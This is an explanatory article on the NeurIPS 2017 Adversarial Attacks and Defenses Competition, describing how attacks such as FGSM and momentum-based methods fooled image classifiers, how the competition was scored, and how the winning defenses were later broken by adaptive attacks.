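# The NeurIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition

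## Why the competition was held and how it worked (May to October 2017)

In the NeurIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition, programs called attacks altered photographs so that image classifiers would mislabel them, and classifiers called defenses were built to label the altered photographs correctly. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organized the competition as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a large annual machine-learning meeting then abbreviated as NIPS and now as NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference received 23 proposals for its first competition track and accepted five, including this one. There was no prize money, but the best teams could expect an invitation to present their work at the conference in December. *Adversarial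 Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), which the organizers wrote with several of the top teams, is the fullest account.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Goodfellow (2018) traces the term to a paper that Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted in late 2013, and credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing similar work earlier that year. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the color values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labeled it a gibbon.

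A color image stores three numbers for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue, on a scale of 0 to 255. The contest limited how much an attack could change any of these numbers, and this limit is written ε. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that entered a team, describes the rule in its account of the contest as a cap on the L∞ norm of the added noise, which is the largest change to any one number. An attack could therefore change every number in the image at once. The contest's maximum ε was 16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had stayed within the same limit for most of their experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, because people see such changes as faint noise if they see them at all.

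The reason that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for the power of such small changes is mostly arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the products. Move every value by ε in whichever direction its weight favors, and the total rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute size of the weights. The rise grows with *n*, although no single value has moved by more than ε. The contest's images measured 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 color values to play with. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. From that idea they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

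$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y*<sub>true</sub> is its correct label, and *J* is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*J* is how much the loss changes per small change in each color value. FGSM uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, and raises or lowers every color value by the full ε, whichever increases the loss. It needs only one gradient computation.

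One large step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image. The 2016 work on the physical world introduced an iterative version, which takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{i+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_i^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_i^{adv}, y_{true})\right)\right\}$$

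The Clip function keeps each color value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, which gives 5 steps when ε is 4 and 20 when ε is 16. They tested both methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification, with 1,000 classes. One-step FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a Google classifier, even at the smallest bounds, but accuracy then fell little further until ε passed 32. The iterative method made much finer changes and caused more errors at the bounds relevant here. To aim for a particular wrong label, an attacker replaces *y*<sub>true</sub> with that label and subtracts the step. The organizers supplied one-step and iterative attacks of this kind as baselines, and most entrants started from them.

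### Attacks on models that the attacker cannot see

Both formulas use the gradient of the model under attack, so an attacker needs the model's parameters to apply them directly. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. The contest instead used black-box attacks without queries, in which the attacker does not know the model and cannot send it inputs to observe its outputs. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), Kurakin's co-written proposal for a follow-up contest, describes the 2017 event as having pitted models against attacks "only indirectly".

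Attacks can work under these conditions because of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. The attacker runs FGSM or a better method on their own model, and the resulting images may also fool the target. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect with a one-step attack closely related to FGSM, at a bound of about 16. Inception v3 mislabeled 22.0% of unaltered images, 69.6% of images altered with its own gradients, and 43.8% of images altered with the gradients of a different network, Inception v4. According to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. A stronger white-box attack does not necessarily transfer better. At the same ε, iterative attacks fool their source model more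 often than one-step attacks do, but they fool other models less often.

The most popular defense in the research literature was adversarial training, which means training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate of a handwritten digit classifier on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On ImageNet the results were misleading. Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabeled 26.6% of images altered with its own gradients but 36.3% of images altered with those of Inception v4. An attacker with full knowledge of the model did worse than one without it, which should not happen if the model is robust. Training had left the loss so sharply curved around each image that the gradient no longer pointed toward the most damaging changes. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing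 the gradient, the error rate for attacks using the model's own gradients rose to 64.8%.

Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which also trains the model on examples made against other, fixed models. The model in training cannot distort those models' gradients. They applied the method to another Google network, Inception-ResNet v2. Under the most damaging of several transferred attacks, its error rate was 44.4% with no defense, 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. White-box iterative attacks still fooled the ensemble-trained model, which the organizers entered in the contest as a baseline defense.

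### Why the organizers wanted a contest

Researchers can easily test an ordinary classifier by counting its errors on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. A defense has no such test set, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Kurakin and colleagues argue that even a whole suite of attacks is insufficient if the defender prepared it, since a new attack may work in a way the defender did not anticipate. People who propose attacks have a similar difficulty, because a high success rate may mean only that they implemented the defense badly.

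In May 2017, the month the organizers announced the contest, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that ten recently proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples all failed against attacks designed to evade them.

In a contest, a defense is tested by strangers who want it to fail. The organizers presented this as a stopgap, "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof" but much closer to a real security situation than an author's own tests. They would have preferred proofs, but thought deep networks were too difficult to analyze for it to be practical to require them. A proof of robustness would cover every possible alteration within the bound, while a contest covers only those that some team thought of and managed to compute in the time allowed. The organizers also had a longer-term motive. They expected AI systems to become much more powerful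 and feared that attackers could use such weaknesses to take control of them, so they considered robustness to adversarial examples part of AI safety.

### Tracks, images and rules

Teams could enter three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label specified for that image. Teams submitted programs in every track, so the organizers could run them on images the teams had never seen. The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

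The organizers wanted a problem that was hard enough to be interesting and familiar enough for teams to reuse existing classifiers. They also wanted images that nobody could already have tuned a model to, so they collected new pictures that fitted ImageNet's classes and appeared in no public dataset. They labeled these with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of the images for development. The organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round, and researchers later used those as a test set, as in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018).

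The contest images were easy to classify, which Tramèr and colleagues say was deliberate. Their baseline model labeled 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with about 80% on ImageNet as a whole. This makes the contest's scores easier to interpret, since very few of that model's errors can have come from the images themselves. Tramèr and colleagues also describe the images as part of ImageNet's test set, which is inconsistent with the organizers' report.

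For each evaluation, the organizers split the images into batches of 100 and drew an ε for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. An attack program received the images and the value of ε, plus the target labels if it was a targeted attack, and wrote out altered images. The organizers' software then clipped these so that no color value differed from the original by more than ε. A defense program received only the altered images, without the value of ε, and had to return a label for each. Every program had 500 seconds per batch. If a program ran over, the software stopped it and moved on to the next batch.

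Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, provided the leaderboard and upload pages. To reduce the risks of running strangers' code, the organizers ran each submission in a Docker container (a sealed software environment) with no access to the outside world. They could spread the final evaluation over 100 virtual machines in Google's cloud because no attack depended on another attack's output, and no defense on another defense's.

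The contest opened at the start of July. Three optional development rounds, on August 1, September 1 and September 15, let teams see how their programs performed on the development images. Only the final round, with a deadline of October 1, counted toward the ranking.

Attackers could neither inspect nor query the final defenses, but they could download a network that many of those defenses contained and run white-box attacks on it. This network was the ensemble adversarially trained baseline, which came first among 70 defenses in the first development round, with 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly, and a majority of the top final defenses built on it.

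### How the scoring worked

An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defense on one image. A defense earned one point for each altered image it labeled correctly. A program that crashed or ran out of time earned nothing for the images it left unprocessed. The organizers excluded any attack that had left even one image unprocessed when they scored the defenses, and excluded defenses for the same reason when they scored the attacks. They wanted to measure classification and were not interested in images that made software crash.

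Write *D* for the set of counted defenses, *A* for the set of counted attacks of both kinds, and *c*(*a*, *d*) for the share of the images that defense *d* labels correctly after attack *a* has altered them. An image that the attack failed to produce counts as correctly labeled, so the attack gains nothing by it. The average score of a non-targeted attack *a* was

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\bigl(1 - c(a,d)\bigr)$$

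For a targeted attack, the share of images to which the defense gives the target label takes the place of 1 − *c*(*a*, *d*). The average score of a defense *d* was

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} c(a,d)$$

Dividing the winners' raw points by their published scores gives 145 counted attacks and 105 counted defenses, and so about 76 million scored classifications.

These averages alone decided the ranking. After the contest the organizers also computed a worst-case score, the success rate against the single most damaging opponent. For a defense it is

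$$\min_{a \in A}\, c(a,d)$$

and for a non-targeted attack it is the lowest rate of misclassification that the attack caused in any one defense.

The two measures can put the same defenses in opposite orders. Suppose, as an invented example, that two defenses face four attacks and label these shares of the altered images correctly:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average score | Worst-case score |
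|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 98% | 98% | 98% | 10% | 76% | 10% |
| Defense B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Defense A wins under the contest's rules, 76 to 70, but an attacker who could choose among the attacks would use the fourth and get past defense A nine times in ten. The average also depends on which attacks are entered. If three more teams had submitted attacks as harmless to defense A as the first three, its average would have risen to about 85%, but it would have been just as vulnerable to the fourth. The defenses' averages in the actual contest were somewhat inflated in this way because they included the targeted attacks, which the organizers describe as much weaker than the non-targeted ones.

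## The winning attacks and why they transferred

Team TSAIL of Tsinghua University won both attack tracks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, its non-targeted attack had an average score of 0.782 in a field of 91. The organizers' best baseline, one-step FGSM, scored 0.346. In the targeted track, with 65 entries, TSAIL scored 0.402, against 0.200 for the best baseline, a 20-step iterative attack. These were the leading non-targeted attacks:

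| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline (FGSM) | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

TSAIL finished only 2,514 points ahead of second place, out of a possible 525,000. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile Communications, competed alone and had the highest worst-case score of any non-targeted attack, two and a half times TSAIL's. FGSM, a method from 2014, placed 44th, so about half of the entries did no better than it did.

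### Momentum

Iterative attacks transfer less well than FGSM, and the members of TSAIL attribute this to overfitting. In *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the source models as the training data and the unknown target as new data. FGSM underfits because it assumes that the loss is linear over too large a distance. Plain iteration overfits because it follows the source model's loss so closely that it can end in a small region of errors that other models do not share.

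Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. The attack keeps a running total of the gradients and steps in the direction of the total, where plain iteration follows only the latest gradient. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) is

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i^{adv}, y_{true})}{\left\|\nabla_x J(x_i^{adv}, y_{true})\right\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1}^{adv} = x_i^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})$$

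The attack starts from the original image, with the total *g*<sub>0</sub> at zero. At each step it computes the gradient and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of its components' absolute values. Dong and colleagues added this division because gradients differ in size from step to step, and a large one could otherwise dominate the total. The attack then multiplies the old total by the decay factor μ, adds the normalized gradient, and moves every color value up or down by α according to the sign of its entry in the total. If μ is zero, this is the plain iterative attack. TSAIL's non-targeted entry set μ to 1.0, which gives every earlier gradient as much weight as the newest. It took ten steps with α = ε/10, so no color value could move by more than ε altogether.

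Take one color value with a normalized gradient of +0.5 at the first step, −0.2 at the second and +0.3 at the third. (Real values are far smaller, since the absolute values of all 268,203 components add up to 1, but only the sign of the total matters.)

| Step | Gradient | Plain iteration moves | Running total | Momentum moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | up | +0.5 | up |
| 2 | −0.2 | down | +0.3 | up |
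| 3 | +0.3 | up | +0.6 | up |

In the plain iterative attack, the second step cancels the first. At ε = 16, each step changes the color value by 1.6, so after three steps this attack has raised the value by 1.6. The attack with momentum takes all three steps in the same direction and raises it by 4.8.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all of their models labeled correctly, with ε at 16 and ten steps. Adversarial examples made with Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of the images with FGSM, 22.8% with plain iteration and 48.8% with momentum. Adding momentum did not reduce the success rate against Inception v3 itself, which both iterative methods fooled almost every time. When they varied μ from 0 to 2, transfer was best at about 1.0.

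An earlier experiment on the contest's development images shows the overfitting more directly. Dong and colleagues attacked eight models together and tested the resulting images on VGG-16, an older network outside the group. As they raised the number of steps from 4 to 20, the success rate of plain iteration against VGG-16 fell from 59.5% to 42.8%, while the success rate with momentum rose from 74.0% to 77.9%.

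They offer two explanations. Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which may move the image past regions where only one model errs. Steadier directions also make the total change larger, as in the example above, and larger changes may transfer better. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM changes nearly every color value by the full ε and still transferred much less well than momentum.

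Momentum's advantage has held up in later tests by other researchers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples with the network ResNet-50 and tried them on 13 models and defenses, including ResNet-50 itself. The average success rate was 27.7% for plain iteration and 38.3% for momentum. Newer methods do much better, but many still use MI-FGSM as their base.

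### Attacking eight models at once

Momentum alone did little against adversarially trained networks. Adversarial examples made with any one ordinary model fooled the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the organizers' baseline defense, less than 16% of the time. TSAIL therefore attacked an ensemble, combining the outputs of several models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already shown in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that this helps. An alteration that fools many differently built models at once is more likely to exploit a weakness they share, and so to fool another model too.

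TSAIL averaged the models' logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. An attacker can also average the probabilities, or compute each model's loss separately and average the losses. In one test, Dong and colleagues used momentum to attack three ordinary models, and the resulting images fooled Inception v4 81.2% of the time when they averaged logits, 77.4% when they averaged probabilities and 72.5% when they averaged losses. Their explanation is that when the attacker averages losses, each model's contribution to the gradient grows with its own error, so the models that are easiest to fool dominate the step. Averaging logits produces one joint prediction with one error, which scales every model's contribution equally.

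The winning non-targeted attack used eight models. Four were trained normally: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet. The other four were adversarially trained: three versions of Inception v3 and the organizers' baseline defense. Seven of the eight had equal weight, and the Inception v3 with standard adversarial training had a quarter of that weight.

Kurakin and colleagues list the 101-layer ResNet, but the final version of TSAIL's paper, renamed *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, lists the 152-layer one. The 101-layer network is probably correct, because the paper's first version, from the month of the contest deadline, describes experiments on the same eight models with that network as the ResNet.

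To measure transfer from ensembles, Dong and colleagues left out one model at a time, attacked the others together and tried the results on the missing one. They used three source models and ten steps for the ordinary targets, and six source models and 20 steps for the adversarially trained ones. The table gives the success rates at ε = 16:

| Model left out | FGSM | Plain iteration | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
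| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with two other models | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with three other models | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

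With several source models, even plain iteration transferred better than FGSM, the reverse of the result with a single model. This fits the comparison between crafting an adversarial example and training a model, since adding source models reduces overfitting just as adding training data does.

The last row matters most for the contest, because many of the top defenses contained that network. The momentum attack fooled it on 23.3% of the images when it was missing from the ensemble. In the earlier experiment on the development images, when it was one of the eight source models, the attack fooled it on 96.8% after eight steps. The defenses added other protections, so TSAIL's entry did not have full knowledge of them. But a good part of the entry's average score probably came from including public networks that the defenses also used, and less from transfer to models outside the ensemble.

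### Random transformations and a trained attack network

Huang's entry attacked seven models iteratively, using random variations of the image instead of TSAIL's momentum. It computed gradients on a few copies of the image, each changed by random noise and a small random projective transformation, which distorts a picture the way photographing it from a slightly different angle does. Averaging these gradients favors alterations that survive small distortions over ones that work only when every pixel is exactly in place.

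Huang also changed the ensemble during the attack. Ordinary networks were usually fooled after three or four steps and adversarially trained ones took longer, so there was little point in using later steps on networks that were already fooled. Huang chose the step sizes and the models for each step by trial and error on the development images.

In Huang's own test at ε = 16, on 18,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled Inception v4 on 91.7% of the images and the two ensemble adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 on 62.8% and 58.1%. None of these three networks was among the seven in Huang's ensemble. TSAIL's figures for the two Inception v3 versions were 37.6% and 40.3%. The comparison is rough because Huang required only that Inception v3 label the original photographs correctly, and the other networks would have mislabeled some of them even without an attack. Still, gaps of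 25 and 18 points are large, and they are consistent with Huang's better worst-case score in the contest.

Like Huang's attack, the one with the next-best worst-case score among the top five made smooth changes to the image. toshi-k's *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017* describes taking 15 iterative steps against three models and blurring the gradient at each step, so that neighboring pixels changed together. Smooth changes are harder to filter out. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose fourth-placed defense smoothed each image before classifying it, reported that smoothed attacks could fool defenses of this kind 50 to 60% of the time. Several other leading defenses also processed the image first, which may be why neither Huang's attack nor toshi-k's did very badly against any defense, although the scores alone cannot establish that.

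*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an attack that combines momentum with random transformations of the image at each step. The attack fooled a set of top contest defenses and official baselines on 73.0% of images, 6.6 percentage points more than TSAIL's winning entry.

Team iwiwi, from Preferred Networks, trained a neural network to produce the alterations. In training, this attack network altered an image and an existing classifier labeled the result. The team then used the gradient of the classifier's loss, passed back through the altered image, to adjust the attack network. The team used eight classifiers so that the attack would not depend on the quirks of any one. The team gave the network a separate output for each whole-number ε from 4 to 16, although the contest used only four of these values. The network also took gradients from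 the organizers' baseline defense as input, and the team called these gradients "gradient hints".

Training used 128 graphics processors, but the attack took only 76 seconds per 100 images, against 423 for TSAIL's. It was faster because it did not repeat the gradient computation over many steps and models. Akiba, in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, says the attack was fast because it needed only forward computation and no gradients. This is not quite right, because the program that iwiwi released as *nips17 adversarial attack* also loads the baseline defense to compute the gradient hints.

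The images looked unlike those of other teams. The attack network flattened fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and added patterns resembling jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then seemed to label the pictures as jigsaw puzzles, an ImageNet class, although the team had not set that label as a target. The attack also came first in another participant's ranking, which was modeled on Google's PageRank for web pages and gave more weight to success against strong defenses. Akiba suggests that the leading defenses coped badly with an attack so different from the rest. Even so, at least one defense limited it to 13.5%.

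### Why targeted attacks transferred poorly

The targeted attacks scored far lower, and every one of them had a worst-case score of zero. A targeted attack must make the model choose one particular label out of ImageNet's 999 wrong ones. An image that fools two models may lead them to different wrong labels.

Team FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track with a score of 0.368, used single models to make ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images, then tried them on other models. The attacks generally produced the target label in the model used to make them, even if it was adversarially trained. They also lowered the accuracy of the other models, but those models gave the target label to almost none of the images.

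Attacking an ensemble helped only against ordinary models. Dong and colleagues repeated their test with one model left out, using targeted attacks and an ε of 48, three times the contest's maximum. The momentum attack produced the target label in almost 100% of cases on the six source models, in 11.4 to 17.6% on an ordinary model left out of the ensemble, and in less than 1% on an adversarially trained one.

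TSAIL saw no targeted attacks transfer while preparing its entry, so it aimed at networks that defenders were likely to use. At ε = 4 it attacked only Inception v3 and the organizers' baseline defense, with two-thirds of the weight on the baseline. At larger bounds it attacked five networks, and these two together had 8/11 of the weight. The winning score of 0.402 is therefore probably better evidence of how many defenses resembled public networks than of how well targeted attacks transfer. TSAIL also replaced the sign function in the update with a finer rule that could leave a color value unchanged or move it by one or two units in either direction.

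Some methods that improved non-targeted attacks made targeted ones worse. Huang found that random transformations sharply reduced targeted success even against the source models, which usually gave the images a wrong label other than the target. Huang therefore left the transformations out of the targeted entry. toshi-k found that blurring the gradient sometimes did harm too, and blurred it much less in the targeted attack. Team iwiwi's jigsaw images suggest that a particular wrong label can transfer to many models if the attack can choose a suitable one, but in the targeted track the organizers chose the label.

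FatFingers responded by trying to fool as many known models as possible within the time limit. The team averaged the models' losses because averaging their probabilities gave worse results. Suppose one model gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. Raising the second probability to 0.01 lowers the loss computed from the average probability by only about 0.01, but it lowers the average of the two losses by 1.15. Averaging the losses therefore keeps the attack optimizing against the model it hasn't yet fooled.

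TSAIL's non-targeted tests, in which averaging losses came last, are consistent with this. A non-targeted attack tries to raise the loss on the correct label, which is most sensitive in models that already give that label a low probability. Averaging losses therefore focuses a non-targeted attack on models it has already fooled, whereas it focuses a targeted attack on models it has yet to fool. FatFingers also skipped a model at any step where that model's loss was already small enough, which left more time for the adversarially trained networks.

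The contest's time limit was part of the problem for targeted attacks. It restricted toshi-k's to 14 steps, and TSAIL's took 20 or 40. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study which found that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks too early. With enough steps, plain iteration combined with simple transfer techniques did well, and a loss based directly on the target's logit did better. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark allows ten steps for non-targeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

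## The winning defenses, and their failure against informed attackers (October 2017 to mid-2018)

TSAIL won the defense track as well as both attack tracks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, its defense labeled 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% when it faced the attack that hurt it most. The table gives the top five of the 107 entries, the entry with the best worst-case score, and the best baseline, which was the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2:

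| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.953 | 0.118 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.924 | 0.252 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.915 | 0.267 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 0.912 | 0.292 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.911 | 0.068 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.872 | 0.536 | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline | 0.773 | 0.019 | 17 |

Rafael Moraes would have won if the organizers had ranked defenses by worst-case score, meaning the score against the most damaging attack. Moraes's defense also ran as fast as the baseline. The organizers' report describes the methods of several leading teams but not Moraes's.

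The two scores differ so much because the average gave equal weight to 145 attacks of very uneven strength, and the many weak ones pushed it up. The attacks produced 725,000 altered images, and TSAIL's defense mislabeled 33,956 of them. One attack caused 4,408 of those errors, or 13%, but removing it would have raised TSAIL's average only from 95.3% to 95.9%.

### Training a denoiser on the classifier's features

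The changes an attack makes look like noise, so an obvious defense is to remove them before the image reaches the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first tried a standard denoiser, a neural network trained to estimate the noise in an altered image and subtract it, so that each pixel matched the original photograph as closely as possible. At ε = 16, this removed more than 60% of the difference from the original. But it did not improve the accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, which labeled 14.4% of the images correctly without the denoiser and 13.8% with it.

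To find out why, the team compared each layer's output for the denoised image with its output for the original. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the network the disturbance was almost as large as it would have been without denoising. Random noise caused much less disturbance there.

The team therefore changed what the denoiser had to match. The new loss was

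$$L = \left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|_1$$

where *x* is the original image, *x̂* is the denoised one, and *f<sub>l</sub>* is the output of layer *l* of the classifier. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the two outputs. Training adjusts only the denoiser and leaves the classifier as it was. The team called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). With the logits as the layer to match, accuracy on the same altered images was 69.2%, and with the last convolutional layer it was 67.4%. The logit version lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only half a percentage point.

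Liao and colleagues found that HGD cancels part of the attack and also adds changes of its own, which push the classifier back toward the correct label. HGD is not really a denoiser, because its output differs more from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial example does.

TSAIL's contest entry averaged the logits of four networks: ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101 and two trained with ensemble adversarial training, one of them the organizers' baseline. Each network had its own denoiser, trained to match the last convolutional layer. The training set had 14 versions of each of 15,000 photographs, with one unaltered, one with random noise, and twelve from attacks at ε = 16. According to the supplement by Liao and colleagues, six of the twelve attacks used the same eight public networks as TSAIL's own non-targeted entry. Other teams attacked many of these networks too. The denoisers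 had therefore trained on attacks very similar to those they would face, which probably helped the score.

In a less flattering test in the supplement, Liao and colleagues attacked five other networks together and tried the images on two single Inception v3 models, one with HGD and one with ensemble adversarial training. At ε = 16, HGD led by 70.5% to 50.2% against one-step attacks, but the two were nearly equal against eight-step attacks, at 59.4% and 59.3%. Liao and colleagues nevertheless describe HGD there as better "by a large margin".

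Liao and colleagues called the test behind the 69.2% figure "white-box" because the attacks used the gradients of Inception v3, the network that HGD was protecting. But they computed those gradients without the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that these were oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's terminology, meaning that the attacker doesn't know a defense is in place. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed against the specific defense being tested.

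### Random resizing and median filtering

The runner-up, iyswim, put two random operations in front of the organizers' baseline. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The defense enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels. An image *r* pixels wide and high can take (331 − *r* + 1)² positions, so a 310-pixel image has 22 × 22 = 484. The contest entry used sizes from 310 to 330 pixels, which makes 3,794 combinations of size and position. It averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns and flipped the image left to right in about half of them.

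None of this required training, and it raised the baseline's average score from 0.773 to 0.924. The network was the same, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the random operations and the averaging.

The method works because iterative attacks fit their changes closely to the exact input of the network. Xie and colleagues showed this by placing a 330-pixel image in a 331-pixel frame, which allows only four positions. They used an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner to fool Inception v3 in three of the positions, and its accuracy there fell to 0.8%. Its accuracy was 70.2% in the fourth position, one pixel away. The shift hardly helped against FGSM, a one-step attack. Ensemble adversarial training protects against one-step attacks, so the team combined it with their method.

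Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the random operations. Their strongest attacker computed changes against 21 fixed patterns at once. With one-step changes of up to 10 units per color value, this attack reduced the accuracy of a randomized Inception v3 to 32.8%, while the adversarially trained network with the same random operations kept 87.9%. An attack on all 12,528 patterns (the full range of sizes, from 299 up) would be stronger, but they called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

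Berdibekov's fourth-placed defense, entered under the name erko, was simpler. It replaced each color value with the median of a two-by-two-pixel window, which can remove specks while keeping edges sharp. It then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks.

In Berdibekov's tests at ε = 16, the median filter made little difference to ordinary networks. Attacks made with seven ordinary networks fooled Inception v4 on 80.6% of images without the filter and 75.6% with it. The filter did help adversarially trained networks against attacks made with their own gradients. An averaged ensemble of four such networks mislabeled all of these images without the filter, but only 39.4% with it. Berdibekov acknowledged that this was not quite a white-box test, because the attacks were computed on the networks without the filter. Against attacks made with the seven ordinary networks,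 the filter raised the ensemble's error rate from 28.8% to 35.0%. Berdibekov therefore speculated that median filtering does not clean adversarial examples at all.

### The 2018 attacks

Within months, three groups of researchers attacked the top two teams' methods with full knowledge of how they worked. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, chose these methods because they wanted the strongest examples of each type of defense. They started from the fact that a defense's accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack, and they called the gap between the two "obscurity". A defense can score well because it leaves few adversarial examples, or because the attack used in the test is bad at finding them.

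HGD took no new technique to break. The denoiser is a neural network, so together with the classifier it forms one longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. Write *f* for the classifier and *D* for the denoiser. The oblivious attack follows the first of these gradients and the adaptive attack follows the second:

$$\nabla_x J\bigl(f(x),\, y_{true}\bigr) \qquad\qquad \nabla_x J\bigl(f(D(x)),\, y_{true}\bigr)$$

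Uesato and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), essentially the iterative attack from a random starting point. At ε = 2, half the contest's smallest bound, HGD's accuracy was 75% against the oblivious attack and 0% against the adaptive one. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% with an adaptive PGD attack at ε = 4. When they chose a specific wrong label in advance, the attack produced it every time.

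Randomization needed one more step, because the gradient for one size and position is a poor guide to the next. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the boundaries between classes very much. The adversarial examples are still there, but the usual search no longer finds them. (HGD's gradients were perfectly usable, and the earlier tests had simply left the denoiser out.) Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around the randomness by averaging. If *t* is a random resizing and padding, the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, which a few samples can approximate:

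$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[J(f(t(x)), y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\nabla_x J(f(t(x)), y)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\bigl(f(t_i(x)), y\bigr)$$

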